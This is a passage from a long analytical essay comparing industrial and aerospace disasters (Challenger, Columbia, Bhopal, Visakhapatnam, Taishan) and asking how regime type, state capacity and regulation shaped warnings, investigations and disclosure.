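All seven earlier shuttle flights with damaged joints had landed safely, so damage did not always lead to disaster. Dalal and his colleagues estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. By those estimates, waiting for a 60°F day would have removed most of that risk. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern during the call before the Challenger launch, he said he couldn't. The flight records would have let him make a rough estimate, so poor analysis, as well as rank, contributed to the decision to launch.

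The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, found a similar gap in estimates for the whole vehicle. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 flights and managers at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure would mean about one loss in 300 years of daily launches. The shuttle's 24 successful flights did not disprove the engineers' estimate, because at a risk of 1 in 100 the chance of 24 successes in a row is 79%.

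### What the Rogers Commission changed

President Reagan appointed the Commission six days after the accident. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, led it, and the members included the astronauts Neil Armstrong and Sally Ride. After learning about the call, the Commission asked NASA to keep everyone involved in the launch decision out of the investigation. It held hearings from 6 February to 2 May 1986 and published the transcripts. It reported in June, a little over four months after the accident, which was even faster than the Kemeny Commission.

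NASA did not fly another shuttle until September 1988. It redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and set up a new safety office at headquarters. It also began to rank its critical parts by risk, which a National Academies committee called "a significant step forward". But Boisjoly wrote in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol had rethought risk adequately. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reported fears that NASA's culture and its worries about political opposition would lead it to repeat its mistakes on the space station.

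### Columbia and how long the lesson lasted

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas on re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, chaired by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, reported in August. NASA had set up the board and gave it more independence after members of Congress objected.

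NASA's design rules did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but foam had fallen on most flights without causing the loss of a crew. In October 2002 a piece of foam dented a booster, and NASA kept flying. During Columbia's mission, engineers tried three times to get photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. Analysts estimated the damage with a model based on foam fragments hundreds of times smaller than the piece that hit Columbia, an even larger extrapolation than the one from 53 to 31°F for Challenger. NASA was also trying to complete a stage of the space station by February 2004, and some managers had a screensaver counting down to the date.

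The board consulted Vaughan and concluded that NASA had returned to the habits of 1986. The engineers who analysed the foam strike on Columbia told managers that it did not endanger the crew, although others were still worried. *Feynman's Challenger appendix*, a blog post, therefore oversimplifies the Columbia accident when it describes both accidents as cases of managers dismissing engineers who had recognised the danger.

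*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* describes a study of the shuttle's heat-shield tiles that NASA supported in 1988, after its head of mission safety and some astronauts raised concerns. NASA kept the technical lesson about the boosters, and the new joint worked on all 110 remaining launches, but within 17 years the agency had lost much of the organisational lesson. The Soviet programme had another launch-pad disaster in March 1980, when a Vostok rocket exploded during fuelling at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, and killed 48 people.

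### How good a match the two disasters are

| Accident | Earlier warning | Who knew of it | Who investigated | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-16 | A leak and electrical faults the day before | Nedelin, Yangel and officers at the range | Brezhnev's internal commission | More than 28 years |
| Challenger | Joint tests in 1977 and eroded rings from 1981 | Thiokol and Marshall, and headquarters in part | The Rogers Commission | 4 months |
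| Columbia | Foam strikes on earlier flights | Shuttle managers and engineers | Gehman's board | Nearly 7 months |

In both 1960 and 1986 a state agency was in a hurry, the vehicle had known faults, and those who wanted to launch outranked those who wanted to wait. But the accidents were a quarter of a century apart, and the R-16 was a weapon on its first, secret test, while Challenger was a civil spacecraft on the programme's 25th flight. Because television showed the Challenger launch live, no American government could have claimed that the crew had died in an air crash, so the speed with which the public learned of the accident is poor evidence about the regime. The conference call is better evidence because it took place in private, and the public learned its details from a commission that questioned the participants and published their answers.

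A fairer comparison with the R-16 disaster is the August 1965 fire in a Titan II missile silo near Searcy, Arkansas, which killed 53 workers who were modifying the silo around a fuelled missile. Both countries thus allowed dangerous work around fuelled missiles, but the United States did not keep the deaths secret. Newspapers reported the fire the next day, although the missile was part of the American nuclear force. The comparison is still imperfect, because most of the dead were civilian contractors from nearby towns, whose deaths would have been much harder to hide than deaths at a closed Soviet test range.

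The two cases are also the opposite of what Sen's argument about information would predict. The warning did not reach the people in charge of the launch in the democracy, while in the Soviet Union it reached Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, who was in charge at the pad, although nothing suggests that Khrushchev heard it. Selectorate theory also cannot easily explain Nedelin's decision as indifference to other people's safety, since he was sitting closer to the missile than many of the men he put at risk.

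## Bhopal and weak safety enforcement in a democracy

In both launch disasters, the objections stayed inside the programme. At Bhopal, in central India, a journalist had published his warnings two years before the accident and had written to the head of the state government. India had competitive elections, independent courts and a free press when the accident happened in December 1984, so Bhopal is the strongest evidence against the claim that democracy protects people from industrial accidents.

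The Bhopal plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the American chemical company Union Carbide. The parent company held 50.9% of the shares and India's government held 22%, according to Broughton's *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (2005). The plant made a pesticide, Sevin, from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic liquid that evaporates easily. Planners had set the site aside for light industry and commerce, and the authorities at first approved only the mixing of ready-made chemicals there. Competition later pushed the subsidiary to make its own MIC, starting in 1980.

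### How the gas escaped

MIC reacts with water to form methylamine and carbon dioxide, and the reaction gives off heat. Once MIC is warm enough, its molecules also join together in threes, which gives off more heat. The heat speeds up both reactions, which can lead to a runaway reaction. The plant's designers therefore specified storage at around 0°C.

Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985) reconstructs the accident from Union Carbide's own investigation. In June 1984 the plant shut down its refrigeration, and the stored methyl isocyanate (MIC) warmed to between 15 and 20°C. Staff disconnected the temperature alarm instead of resetting it for the warmer tanks. In October operators ran a distillation column too hot and sent MIC containing 12 to 16% chloroform into tank 610, although the limit was 0.5%. MIC production then stopped, leaving 41 tonnes in that tank.

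On the night of 2 December, between 450 and 900 kilograms of water entered the MIC tank. Even 900 kilograms could react, molecule for molecule, with only about 7% of the MIC, so the water was mainly a trigger. The heat from this reaction broke down the chloroform in the tank, and the breakdown products corroded the steel. Iron from the steel then catalysed further reactions.

At 11 pm the pressure in the tank had risen noticeably since the previous reading, but a new shift had just started and the operator saw a figure within the normal range. At about 12.15 am the gauge reached the top of its scale. The safety valve opened and stayed open for about two hours, releasing roughly 20 tonnes an hour.

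| Safeguard | Purpose | State that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | To keep MIC cold and slow any reaction | Off since June |
| Temperature alarm | To warn of a reaction | Disconnected |
| Spare tank | To take MIC in an emergency | Empty, but nobody used it |
| Scrubber, a tower of caustic soda | To neutralise escaping gas | On standby until a supervisor started the pumps |
| Flare | To burn escaping gas | Out of service for maintenance |
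| Water curtain | To absorb gas in the open air | Too low to reach the top of the vent |
| Toxic gas alarm | To warn people | Silent until about 1 am |

*The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (National Research Council, 2012) notes that the caustic soda in the scrubber was warm the next morning, so the scrubber may have neutralised some of the gas. Macleod argues in *Impressions of Bhopal* (2014) that the plant could have avoided the catastrophe or made it much less severe if every system had been working.

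The gas was heavier than air and spread along the ground through crowded streets. Many people ran out of their homes into the gas. The plant had no alarm or emergency plan for its neighbours, and nobody had told them what to do. Macleod thinks that staying indoors with a wet cloth over the nose and mouth might have saved many of them, and that teaching them to do this would have cost almost nothing.

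### How many people died

The official death toll from Bhopal has kept rising. A minister told parliament in January 1985 that 1,408 people had died, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Technical enquiry into the leakage of Methyl-Isocynate gas* (1985). The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2023) gives later figures of 2,660 in 1988, about 3,000 in 1989, 5,295 in 2010 and 5,479 in October 2022.

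The last two figures come from the compensation system, which required evidence that many poor families struggled to produce. Independent estimates are much higher. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* gives up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. These estimates are also uncertain, because nobody measured people's exposure at the time and many of those exposed left the city permanently. The official figure is probably too low, though the surviving records can't show by how much.

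### The sabotage claim

Investigators agree that water entered the tank but disagree about how. *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas* (Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues, 1985), India's official inquiry, favoured an accidental cause. Workers had been washing a filter more than 100 metres away without first inserting a metal plate to seal off the pipe, and according to the report, the water reached the tank through a shared vent line.

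Union Carbide's consultants, Arthur D. Little, argued in 1988 that a disgruntled worker had attached a hose directly to the tank. They cited a missing pressure gauge, a running hose and altered log sheets. History Today's *Clearing the Fog* reports that they also argued against the washing theory, calculating that the water had to climb 3.1 metres but that the hose could raise it only 21 centimetres with three drains open. The article responds that one of the drains was blocked for a time, which may have let the pressure build up. Investigators who drilled into the pipe two months after the leak found no water in it, but the hot gas could have driven it out.

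Most investigators outside the company still reject the sabotage theory. The evidence is circumstantial, the workers on shift deny sabotage, and the consultants worked for a company with billions of dollars at stake. Even J. Mukund, the plant's manager, conceded a year after the accident that there was "no direct evidence", according to *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility*. Srinivasa Varadarajan, who led the official inquiry, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times article *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians* that the safety manuals found at the plant did not mention the danger of mixing water with stored MIC, and asked why a saboteur would know more than the company's engineers.

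Water may also have entered the tank by a simpler accidental route. Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, explain that the subsidiary had saved money by building the tanks' vent pipes from carbon steel instead of stainless steel. A constant flow of nitrogen was supposed to keep the pipes dry. When the pumps that moved MIC proved unreliable, operators began pushing it out with nitrogen pressure, which meant closing the vents and interrupting the flow. The pipes rusted, the rust turned MIC vapour into a solid that clogged them, and staff took to flushing them with water. Tank 610 would not hold pressure in the days before the accident, so someone may have flushed its leaking valve directly. Nobody has proved this either, but it doesn't require sabotage or water rising through a long pipe.

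The company argued that no safety system can protect against deliberate harm. That is a weak defence for a plant whose refrigeration and flare were out of action, since those safeguards would have worked the same way whether the water got in by sabotage or by accident.

### Warnings that anyone could read

A leak of phosgene, another poison gas, killed a worker at the plant in December 1981. A second leak two weeks later put 25 workers in hospital. According to Madhyamam's *Bhopal lawyer predicted 1984 gas tragedy but was unable to prevent it*, a local lawyer sent the company a formal notice and was still collecting documents for a lawsuit when the MIC escaped.

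In May 1982 a team from Union Carbide's American headquarters inspected the plant and found 61 problems, 30 of them major. *Bhopal Lives* adds that managers later cut the maintenance crew from six workers to two and called local people's fears "absolutely baseless". The plant was losing money, and Macleod describes further cuts to staff and training in 1983. She says the parent company did not follow up on its inspectors' recommendations.

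Rajkumar Keswani, a Bhopal journalist, spent nine months investigating the plant. In the autumn of 1982 he published three articles in a small Hindi weekly, one of which said the city was on the brink of a volcano. The Leaflet's *Rajkumar Keswani’s warning about a gas tragedy in Bhopal* reports that he wrote to the chief minister of Madhya Pradesh, Arjun Singh, that November and never got a reply. About six months before the accident, he published another warning. According to NDTV, Singh told the state assembly that he had inspected the plant himself and that all was well.

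The warning therefore reached an elected leader, which did not happen before Three Mile Island or Fukushima. Sen's argument about a free press depends on publicity forcing governments to act, which it didn't do here. Keswani's newspaper had few readers, and he could not prove that a disaster was close, but the state could have sent its own experts to check.

The state had reasons not to scrutinize the plant closely. Broughton found that the local government knew of some safety problems but was reluctant to impose stricter standards because it feared losing a large employer. Mainstream Weekly reported that ministers stayed at the company's guest house and that a local ruling-party politician worked as its legal adviser. In selectorate theory such benefits are private goods, and India's large electorate did not stop politicians from accepting them.

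Elections may have added to the danger. Poor families had built homes beside the plant on land reserved for industry. In 1984 the state government gave many of the city's squatters legal rights to their plots, including some near the plant. This was popular and made the settlements harder to move. About half a million people breathed the gas, roughly 1% of the state's population, so most voters had little to gain from a safer plant.

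Voters also did not punish the government afterwards. The Congress party won about 250 of the 320 seats in the March 1985 state election. The result is only weak evidence that voters were indifferent to the disaster, because the assassination of the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, in October 1984 had created widespread sympathy for her party.

### The same company in West Virginia

Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate (MIC) at a plant of similar design in Institute, West Virginia. The Bhopal and Institute plants had the same parent company but were regulated by different countries. Both countries were democracies, so regime type can't explain the differences between the plants.

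| | Bhopal | Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Storage temperature of MIC in 1984 | 15 to 20°C | Never above 5°C |
| Tank vent pipes | Carbon steel | Stainless steel |
| Serious leak | December 1984, MIC | August 1985, aldicarb oxime |
| Harm | Thousands of deaths | About 100 people in hospital |

In January 1985 a member of India's upper house argued that Union Carbide had deliberately accepted lower standards in India because the law there was lax (Rajya Sabha (1985)). The company answered that the Bhopal plant had broken company standards by running without refrigeration, and that safety was the subsidiary's job, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*. This doesn't clear the parent company, because its own inspectors had seen the plant's condition in 1982. The company also had a more specific warning. Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking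 Bhopal*, a series on a campaign group's website, describes a company survey at Institute in September 1984 that considered a runaway reaction in an MIC tank.

The Institute plant stopped making MIC after the disaster, putting up to 700 jobs at risk, and resumed production in spring 1985. The leak that August happened while regulators, reporters and the company were watching the plant closely. American enforcement did not prevent it, but the federal workplace safety agency later proposed a fine of about $1.4 million for violations at the plant.

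The difference in harm is weak evidence about the quality of regulation, because the two leaks involved different chemicals and far fewer people lived near the Institute plant. Storage temperature is a better comparison, because the same company kept the same chemical cold at Institute and let it warm up at Bhopal. But the Bhopal plant was losing money and close to shutting down, so its managers had more reason to save on refrigeration regardless of what inspectors did.

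### Incentive and capacity

The theories of political survival mostly concern whether leaders gain from protecting people. But a government with every incentive to prevent accidents will still fail if it lacks the capacity to do so. It needs inspectors who understand the plant, courts that decide cases in reasonable time, and officials whose orders companies obey.

According to press reports after the accident, Madhya Pradesh had 15 factory inspectors for more than 8,000 plants. To visit each plant once a year, every inspector would have had to cover more than 500, or about two each working day. The two inspectors responsible for Bhopal were mechanical engineers with little knowledge of chemical hazards.

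Suppose, for example, that a company saves 1 million a year by neglecting its safeguards. If inspectors have a 50% chance each year of catching it and enforcing a penalty, a fine of slightly more than 2 million makes neglect unprofitable. If the chance is 1%, the fine has to exceed 100 million. A weak state would therefore need much harsher penalties than a strong one to deter the same neglect, and it is less able to collect them.

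State capacity is a serious alternative to regime type as an explanation of safety records. American income per person in 1984 was about sixty times India's at market exchange rates, so the United States could pay for more inspectors. Capacity would explain why the same company behaved so differently in the two democracies. It explains much less about Chernobyl, where the Soviet state had excellent engineers who had already found the fault and told the ministry.

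A shortage of inspectors only partly explains the weak enforcement at Bhopal. Even without chemists, the state could have kept new homes away from the plant and made the company tell its neighbours what to do in a leak, but it chose not to. Governments also decide how many inspectors to hire, and a state that has neglected safety for decades will lack the capacity to enforce it even after its leaders start to care. The shortage in 1984 may itself reflect weak incentives in earlier years.

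### Settlement and convictions

India's parliament gave the government the sole right to sue for the victims. An American judge sent the case to India in 1986, as Union Carbide wanted. The government sought about $3.3 billion but settled for $470 million in 1989. That is about $820 for each of the roughly 573,000 claims that officials eventually recorded, although interest and a rising dollar later roughly doubled the payments in rupees. Macleod puts the usual payment for a death at about 100,000 rupees, or five years' wages.

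The *Los Angeles Times* opinion article *Union Carbide's Bhopal Settlement Is a Disaster in Itself* argued that the Indian government accepted a low settlement partly to attract foreign investors. The Supreme Court gave other reasons. Victims needed money at once, and the subsidiary's assets in India were worth only about 1 billion rupees, while the settlement was 7.5 billion. The government would have had to enforce any large judgment through American courts. Both explanations may be true.

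The settlement also ended the criminal cases, but the Supreme Court revived them in 1991. In 2010 a Bhopal court convicted eight Indian executives, one of whom had already died, of causing death by negligence. The other seven were sentenced to two years in prison and fined about $2,100, but got bail the same day. Pateriya (2026), writing in Hindi for ETV Bharat, reported that their appeals were still pending in December 2026, that only three of them were alive, and that nobody had gone to prison. Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman, died in the United States in 2014 without standing trial.

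In 2010 the government asked the Supreme Court to make Union Carbide pay more, arguing that the settlement had undercounted the victims. The Court refused in March 2023. It held that a settlement stands unless there was fraud, and that the government had opposed victims' earlier attempts to reopen this one. The judges also found that the government had never bought the medical insurance that the Court ordered in 1991 for people who might fall ill later, and called this "gross negligence". They wrote that in Indian courts "delay is almost inevitable".

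The state took even longer to deal with the site. In January 2025 trucks carried 337 tonnes of toxic waste from the plant to an incinerator at Pithampur, which finished burning it on 30 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *Madhya Pradesh CM Mohan Yadav Pays Tribute on Bhopal Tragedy Anniversary* (2026). The soil and groundwater remain polluted. Survivors' groups were still demanding a clean-up in December 2026, as The New Indian Express' *42 years on, Bhopal gas tragedy survivors seek justice* (2026) reports.

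| Accident | Earlier warning | Who knew of it | Who investigated | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal | Leaks in 1981–82, the 1982 inspection and Keswani's articles | The company, the chief minister and newspaper readers | The company and government scientists | 3 to 12 months for the failed safeguards; the death toll is still in dispute |

India never completed a full public inquiry. Within days of the disaster, the state government appointed a judge to lead one, but it ended the inquiry a year later, before he had reported. The scientists' study was independent of Union Carbide, but they worked for a government that was suing the company and owned part of its Indian subsidiary.

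### New laws and Visakhapatnam

The United States changed its laws within two years of the Bhopal disaster, partly because of the leak at Institute, West Virginia. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires companies to tell local planners and the public which hazardous chemicals they hold, and requires local committees to write emergency plans. Legislation in 1990 led to detailed rules on managing chemical processes and created an independent board to investigate chemical accidents.

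The right to know addresses one of the failures at Bhopal, where residents did not know what the plant stored or how to protect themselves. It does less when officials ignore warnings. In 2013 a fertiliser store in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The owner had reported its 270 tons of ammonium nitrate to the authorities, but the volunteer firefighters who went to the blaze were unprepared for an explosion. The federal workplace safety agency had last inspected the site in 1985, which shows that enforcement at a small plant can be very thin even in a rich democracy.

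India passed a general environmental law in 1986 and tightened its factory law in 1987. *Establishing the National Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India* lists later rules on hazardous waste and chemical accidents, and a requirement, in force since 1994, to assess the environmental risks of large projects in advance.

A leak at Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, suggests that enforcement lagged behind these laws. On 7 May 2020, styrene vapour escaped from a plastics plant owned by the South Korean company LG Chem and killed 12 people. As at Bhopal, a stored liquid had overheated and begun reacting with itself in a poorly cooled tank during a shutdown, and the plant's siren did not warn the neighbours. A year earlier, the company had admitted that it lacked a valid environmental clearance for its expanded production, but it kept the plant running.

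India responded much better than it had in 1984, compensating victims and exposing causes more quickly. The day after the leak, a national environmental tribunal ordered the company to deposit 500 million rupees. Police arrested the local chief executive, and a committee published its findings within about two months. The state government paid 10 million rupees for each death, far more than Bhopal's families received, even after adjusting for inflation. But inspectors had let the plant run for years without the clearance the law required.

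## China's nuclear regulator and the Taishan fuel damage

No Chinese power reactor is known to have had a severe accident since the first one started up in 1991, even though the Communist Party controls the courts and the press and no leader faces a competitive election. India's elections, courts and free press, by contrast, did not keep the Bhopal plant safe.

China now has the world's second-largest nuclear reactor fleet, after the United States. World Nuclear Association's *China* (2026) lists 64 operable reactors on 1 October 2026, up from about ten in 2010, and 39 under construction. The EIA (2026), the US government's energy statistics agency, put the number under construction at 36 in May.

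### The regulator and its powers

The National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA) licenses and inspects China's civilian reactors. It is part of the Ministry of Ecology and Environment, and its head, Dong Baotong, is a vice-minister there. A separate body, the China Atomic Energy Authority, oversees and promotes the industry. On paper, this arrangement is better than the Soviet one before 1984 or the Japanese one before 2012, when the regulator was part of the ministry that developed or promoted nuclear power.

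However, the NNSA and the state companies that own the reactors answer to the same party leadership. The chairman of China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), one of the largest owners, holds roughly the same official rank as Dong. If the two disagreed about closing a reactor, the leadership would settle the dispute in private, and the NNSA could not turn to an independent court, a rival party or a newspaper.

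The NNSA has grown quickly. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to China* (2016) gives these figures:

| | 2010 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors in operation | 10 | 32 |
| Nuclear staff at headquarters | 59 | 85 |
| Staff of regional offices | 100 | 331 |
| Staff of the technical centre in Beijing | 162 | 600 |
| Total staff per operating reactor | 32 | 32 |

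The ratio in the last row shows that the regulator's staff grew only about as fast as the number of reactors. To keep the same ratio for 64 reactors, it would need about 2,000 people. The budget for nuclear and radiation safety rose from 11 million yuan to 45 million over the same six years. That is too little to pay a thousand people a normal wage, so it probably excludes most salaries and is a poor measure of the regulator's resources.

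The regulator's powers come mainly from the National People's Congress' *Nuclear Safety Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). An operator needs the regulator's permission to choose a site, to build, run or dismantle a reactor, and to change a reactor's operating limits. The rule on operating limits became important at Taishan. The law also bans buildings that house large numbers of people from a restricted zone around each plant, a protection that people beside the Bhopal plant lacked. It entitles the public to information about nuclear safety "in accordance with the law", so in practice the right depends on what other rules allow officials to withhold.

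A second law, the Atomic Energy Law, took effect on 15 January 2026. China Daily's *New law strengthens China's atomic energy oversight* (2025) describes its 62 articles as the foundation of the whole field. According to NPC Observer's *Atomic Energy Law of the People's Republic of China*, the China Atomic Energy Authority was one of its main drafters. In 2016, IAEA reviewers advised that the new law should leave safety entirely to the Nuclear Safety Law, so that it could not restrict the regulator's powers. The enacted law still contains safety provisions, which the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports require several layers of protection and make operators primarily responsible. Both requirements were already in the 2017 law, so the overlap may do no harm unless the regulator and the China Atomic Energy Authority interpret the laws differently.

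### What the foreign reviewers found

China has asked the IAEA to review its regulator three times, in 2010, 2016 and 2025. The reviewers are mostly regulators from other countries. They compare the host's laws and procedures with IAEA standards and make recommendations, which are not binding.

China acted on most of the 2010 team's 39 recommendations, which included more staff and money. By 2016, the reviewers considered 30 of them fully dealt with. At a plant that used radiation sources, the 2016 team learned that the work-safety agency had taken over some of the health ministry's responsibilities. These overlapped with the NNSA's, and the two agencies did not coordinate their supervision. The team left the 2010 recommendation on coordination open. It could not see the latest draft of the Nuclear Safety Law, which was not yet public.

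The team that visited in July 2025 called the NNSA "strong, competent and trusted" (IAEA 2025). The team also asked for a documented method of planning inspections and a full programme to oversee safety culture. Both are surprising gaps for a regulator of 59 reactors. The team warned that the industry's growth would require many more trained regulators.

The 24 members of this team had 12 days and watched Chinese inspectors work at only one nuclear power plant. Their praise is therefore better evidence about the regulator's procedures than about the reactors' condition. A separate IAEA team spent 17 days at San'ao, a new plant about to open, and found its operator committed to safety. Both teams came at the government's request.

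Chinese operators also belong to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded after Chernobyl. Its members inspect each other's plants and keep the reports confidential, as the American industry's INPO does, but such reviews work only if the reviewers learn about a plant's problems.

### The halt after Fukushima

On 16 March 2011, five days after the tsunami in Japan, China's cabinet, the State Council, suspended approvals of new nuclear plants and ordered inspections of every plant in operation or under construction. It was the most expensive safety decision China is known to have made. Approvals resumed in October 2012, but only for a small number of coastal sites and for newer designs. Regulators in democratic Japan had done much less after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

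The halt and a later gap in approvals slowed the building programme. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China* reports a target of 70 gigawatts by the end of 2025, when China had about 62. Missing the target is encouraging if meeting it would have meant compromising safety, but the shortfall doesn't show why the projects were late.

The government's next target is tighter, at about 110 gigawatts in operation by 2030. The reactors now running have a gross capacity of about 68 gigawatts, and those under construction would add 45, for a total of 113. Nearly every reactor under construction would have to open on time to meet the target. Soviet planners also chose the RBMK under a capacity target, so it will matter whether the NNSA can still delay a reactor in 2029.

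### Gas in the cooling water at Taishan

The Taishan plant, on the coast of Guangdong province, has two reactors of a French design called the EPR. Each produces 1,750 megawatts, and unit 1 was the first EPR to operate. The Chinese state company CGN owns 51% of the plant, the French utility EDF owns 30%, and a Guangdong utility owns 19%, according to World Nuclear News' *CGN takes Taishan 1 offline following fuel failure*. Framatome, a subsidiary of EDF, designed the reactors.

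The uranium in such a reactor is held in thin metal tubes called fuel rods, and unit 1 has more than 60,000. Splitting uranium produces xenon and krypton, radioactive gases that hardly react with anything. If a tube cracks, the gases escape into the cooling water, which circulates in a closed loop inside the containment. Operators measure the gas in the water to estimate how many rods are leaking. They can hold the gas in tanks until most of its radioactivity has decayed, then release it. It is common for a few rods to leak, and this is not dangerous in itself, but the damage can spread.

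| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | EDF learned of a possible problem with the fuel rods, as it later told reporters. |
| Late May 2021 | Framatome told the US Department of Energy about a possible problem at Taishan. |
| 3 June | Framatome formally asked for a waiver of American export restrictions so that it could help. |
| 8 June | It asked for a faster decision. |
| 12 or 13 June | The operator said that both units were in service and that the surroundings were normal. |
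| 14 June | CNN published its report. EDF disclosed the rise in gas and asked for a board meeting. |
| 15 June | China's foreign ministry denied any abnormal radiation around the plant. |
| 16 June | The environment ministry said that about five rods were damaged. |
| 22 July | EDF said that under its own procedures it would have shut the reactor down in France. |
| 30 July | CGN announced that it had shut down unit 1. |
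| August 2022 | Unit 1 returned to the grid. |

The American government was involved because it had put CGN on a trade blacklist, the Entity List, so Framatome needed permission to give the plant any help that relied on American technology. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the memo of 8 June that CNN obtained described "an imminent radiological threat to the site and to the public". Six days later Framatome said publicly that the plant was operating within its safety parameters.

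These statements are hard to reconcile unless Framatome exaggerated in the memo, which it had a reason to do. American rules on exporting nuclear know-how make it easier to get permission quickly in a radiological emergency. Framatome also had a motive for its public statement, since it wanted to keep a Chinese customer and sell more EPRs.

The operator first said that environmental indicators were normal, according to Caixin Global's *South China nuclear plant rebuts leak reports* (2021). Hong Kong Free Press' *China says no abnormality in radiation levels around nuclear plant* (2021) quotes a similar statement from the foreign ministry. The Chinese side gave the public no explanation until 16 June, when S&P Global's *China's Taishan-1 reactor has five damaged fuel rods* (2021) reported the environment ministry's estimate of five damaged rods, less than 0.01% of the total. Nuclear Engineering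 International's *Unit 1 of China's Taishan NPP taken off line for repair* gives the design maximum for damaged rods as 0.25%, or about 150 rods. If the ministry's estimate was right, the reactor was far below that limit.

### Did the regulator raise a limit?

In the most serious charge, Framatome accused the NNSA of raising the acceptable radiation limits outside the plant to avoid having to shut it down, according to CNN's original report, *US assessing reported leak at Chinese nuclear power facility* (Cohen, 2021).

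The ministry denied it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the ministry said that the NNSA had reviewed a specification for noble gases in the reactor's coolant, and that this had nothing to do with radiation outside the plant.

The denial still confirms that the regulator was reviewing a gas limit for a reactor that was leaking gas into its coolant. A limit on gas in the coolant is different from a limit outside the plant, because gas in the coolant is still inside the reactor. But the plant eventually has to dispose of that gas, so a looser coolant limit could lead to somewhat larger releases even if the outside limit stayed the same.

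Under the 2017 law, the operator needed the regulator's approval for any such change, so asking for it was the correct procedure. Outsiders would need to see the old and new figures, and the safety analysis behind them, to judge whether the NNSA decided on the merits or did what the operator wanted. No Chinese body outside the government could have demanded those documents, as an American or Japanese inquiry could have.

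### The shutdown and the cause

EDF said from the start that the decision to stop the reactor was not its to make. World Nuclear News' *Operator to decide on Taishan 1 outage, says EDF* reports that EDF asked for an extraordinary board meeting at which the managers would "present all the data and the necessary decisions". The request suggests that EDF did not think it had all the data, even though it owned 30% of the plant and its subsidiary had designed the reactor.

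On 22 July EDF said that the situation was not an emergency, but that under its procedures in France it would have stopped the reactor to assess the damage and keep it from getting worse. CGN announced the shutdown eight days later. EDF's statement may have prompted it, though the plant's managers could have been planning an outage already. They also had a reason to delay one, because Guangdong was short of electricity that summer and factories there faced rationing.

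The French nuclear safety authority, ASN, took an interest in the cause because EDF was about to load similar fuel into its own EPR at Flamanville, in Normandy. ASN attributed the leaks to broken springs in the grids that hold the fuel rods in place. A loose rod vibrates in the flowing water and rubs against its support until the casing wears through. Inspectors also found wear where fuel bundles had rubbed against the steel structure around the core. EDF acknowledged in January 2022 that it had seen similar wear at some of its French reactors.

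In November 2021, CRIIRAD, a French radiation laboratory that campaigns on nuclear issues, passed on an anonymous insider's claim that the shape of the reactor vessel disturbed the flow of water and shook the fuel. ASN's findings fit part of this claim, but they do not show that the EPR has a dangerous defect.

The Chinese authorities had blamed "uncontrollable factors" in making, transporting and loading the fuel, according to NucNet. Weak springs could count as a manufacturing fault, but rubbing inside the core has more to do with the design. The ministry therefore seems to have explained the damage too quickly, though it seems to have been right about how serious it was.

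### A minor fault or a forced disclosure

The case that the fault was physically minor is strong. Framatome and EDF both said that the reactor was within its limits, and Hong Kong's monitoring stations, about 130 kilometres away, found nothing unusual. Nobody has produced evidence of a harmful release. The later repairs took a year, but a long outage can result from caution, difficult inspections or a wait for new fuel.

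The case that outsiders forced the disclosure is about as strong. The operator's first statement came as CNN was preparing or publishing its report, and did not mention damaged rods. The ministry gave the number of damaged rods two days after the story appeared. Framatome had not intended to inform the public either. It wrote a confidential memo to the US government, which had blacklisted its customer, and the memo reached a reporter. Without the blacklist, Framatome would probably have sent its engineers the data they needed, and people in Guangdong might never have heard about the leak.

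Both readings can therefore be true. The silence before June is poor evidence about the regime, because EDF, a listed company in a democracy, had known of a possible problem for eight months and had not announced it. A small fuel leak in France might not have made the news. The contrast after 14 June is more revealing, because a foreign shareholder requested the full data and a foreign regulator gave the most detailed public explanation of the cause. Chinese journalists could report CNN's story, as Caixin did, but had little chance of obtaining the plant's records.

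| Accident | Earlier warning | Who knew of it | Who investigated | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taishan | A possible fuel-rod problem in October 2020 | The operator and EDF | The operator and its French partners; ASN examined the findings | 8 months for the damage, about 15 months for the cause |

These lags are much shorter than the 15-year lag after the 1975 fuel-channel failure at Leningrad. Engineers at other EPRs also learned the lesson, whereas the Soviet ministry kept the cause of the Leningrad accident from other RBMK plants. Taishan's foreign partners did some of what a public inquiry does in a democracy, though only for a reactor in which they had a stake.

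### Why the party might protect its reactors

State ownership can't explain why the Chinese and Soviet records differ, though it is the most obvious candidate. A state that owns its reactors loses money when one fails, as Olson's argument about the stationary bandit implies, but the Soviet state owned its reactors too.

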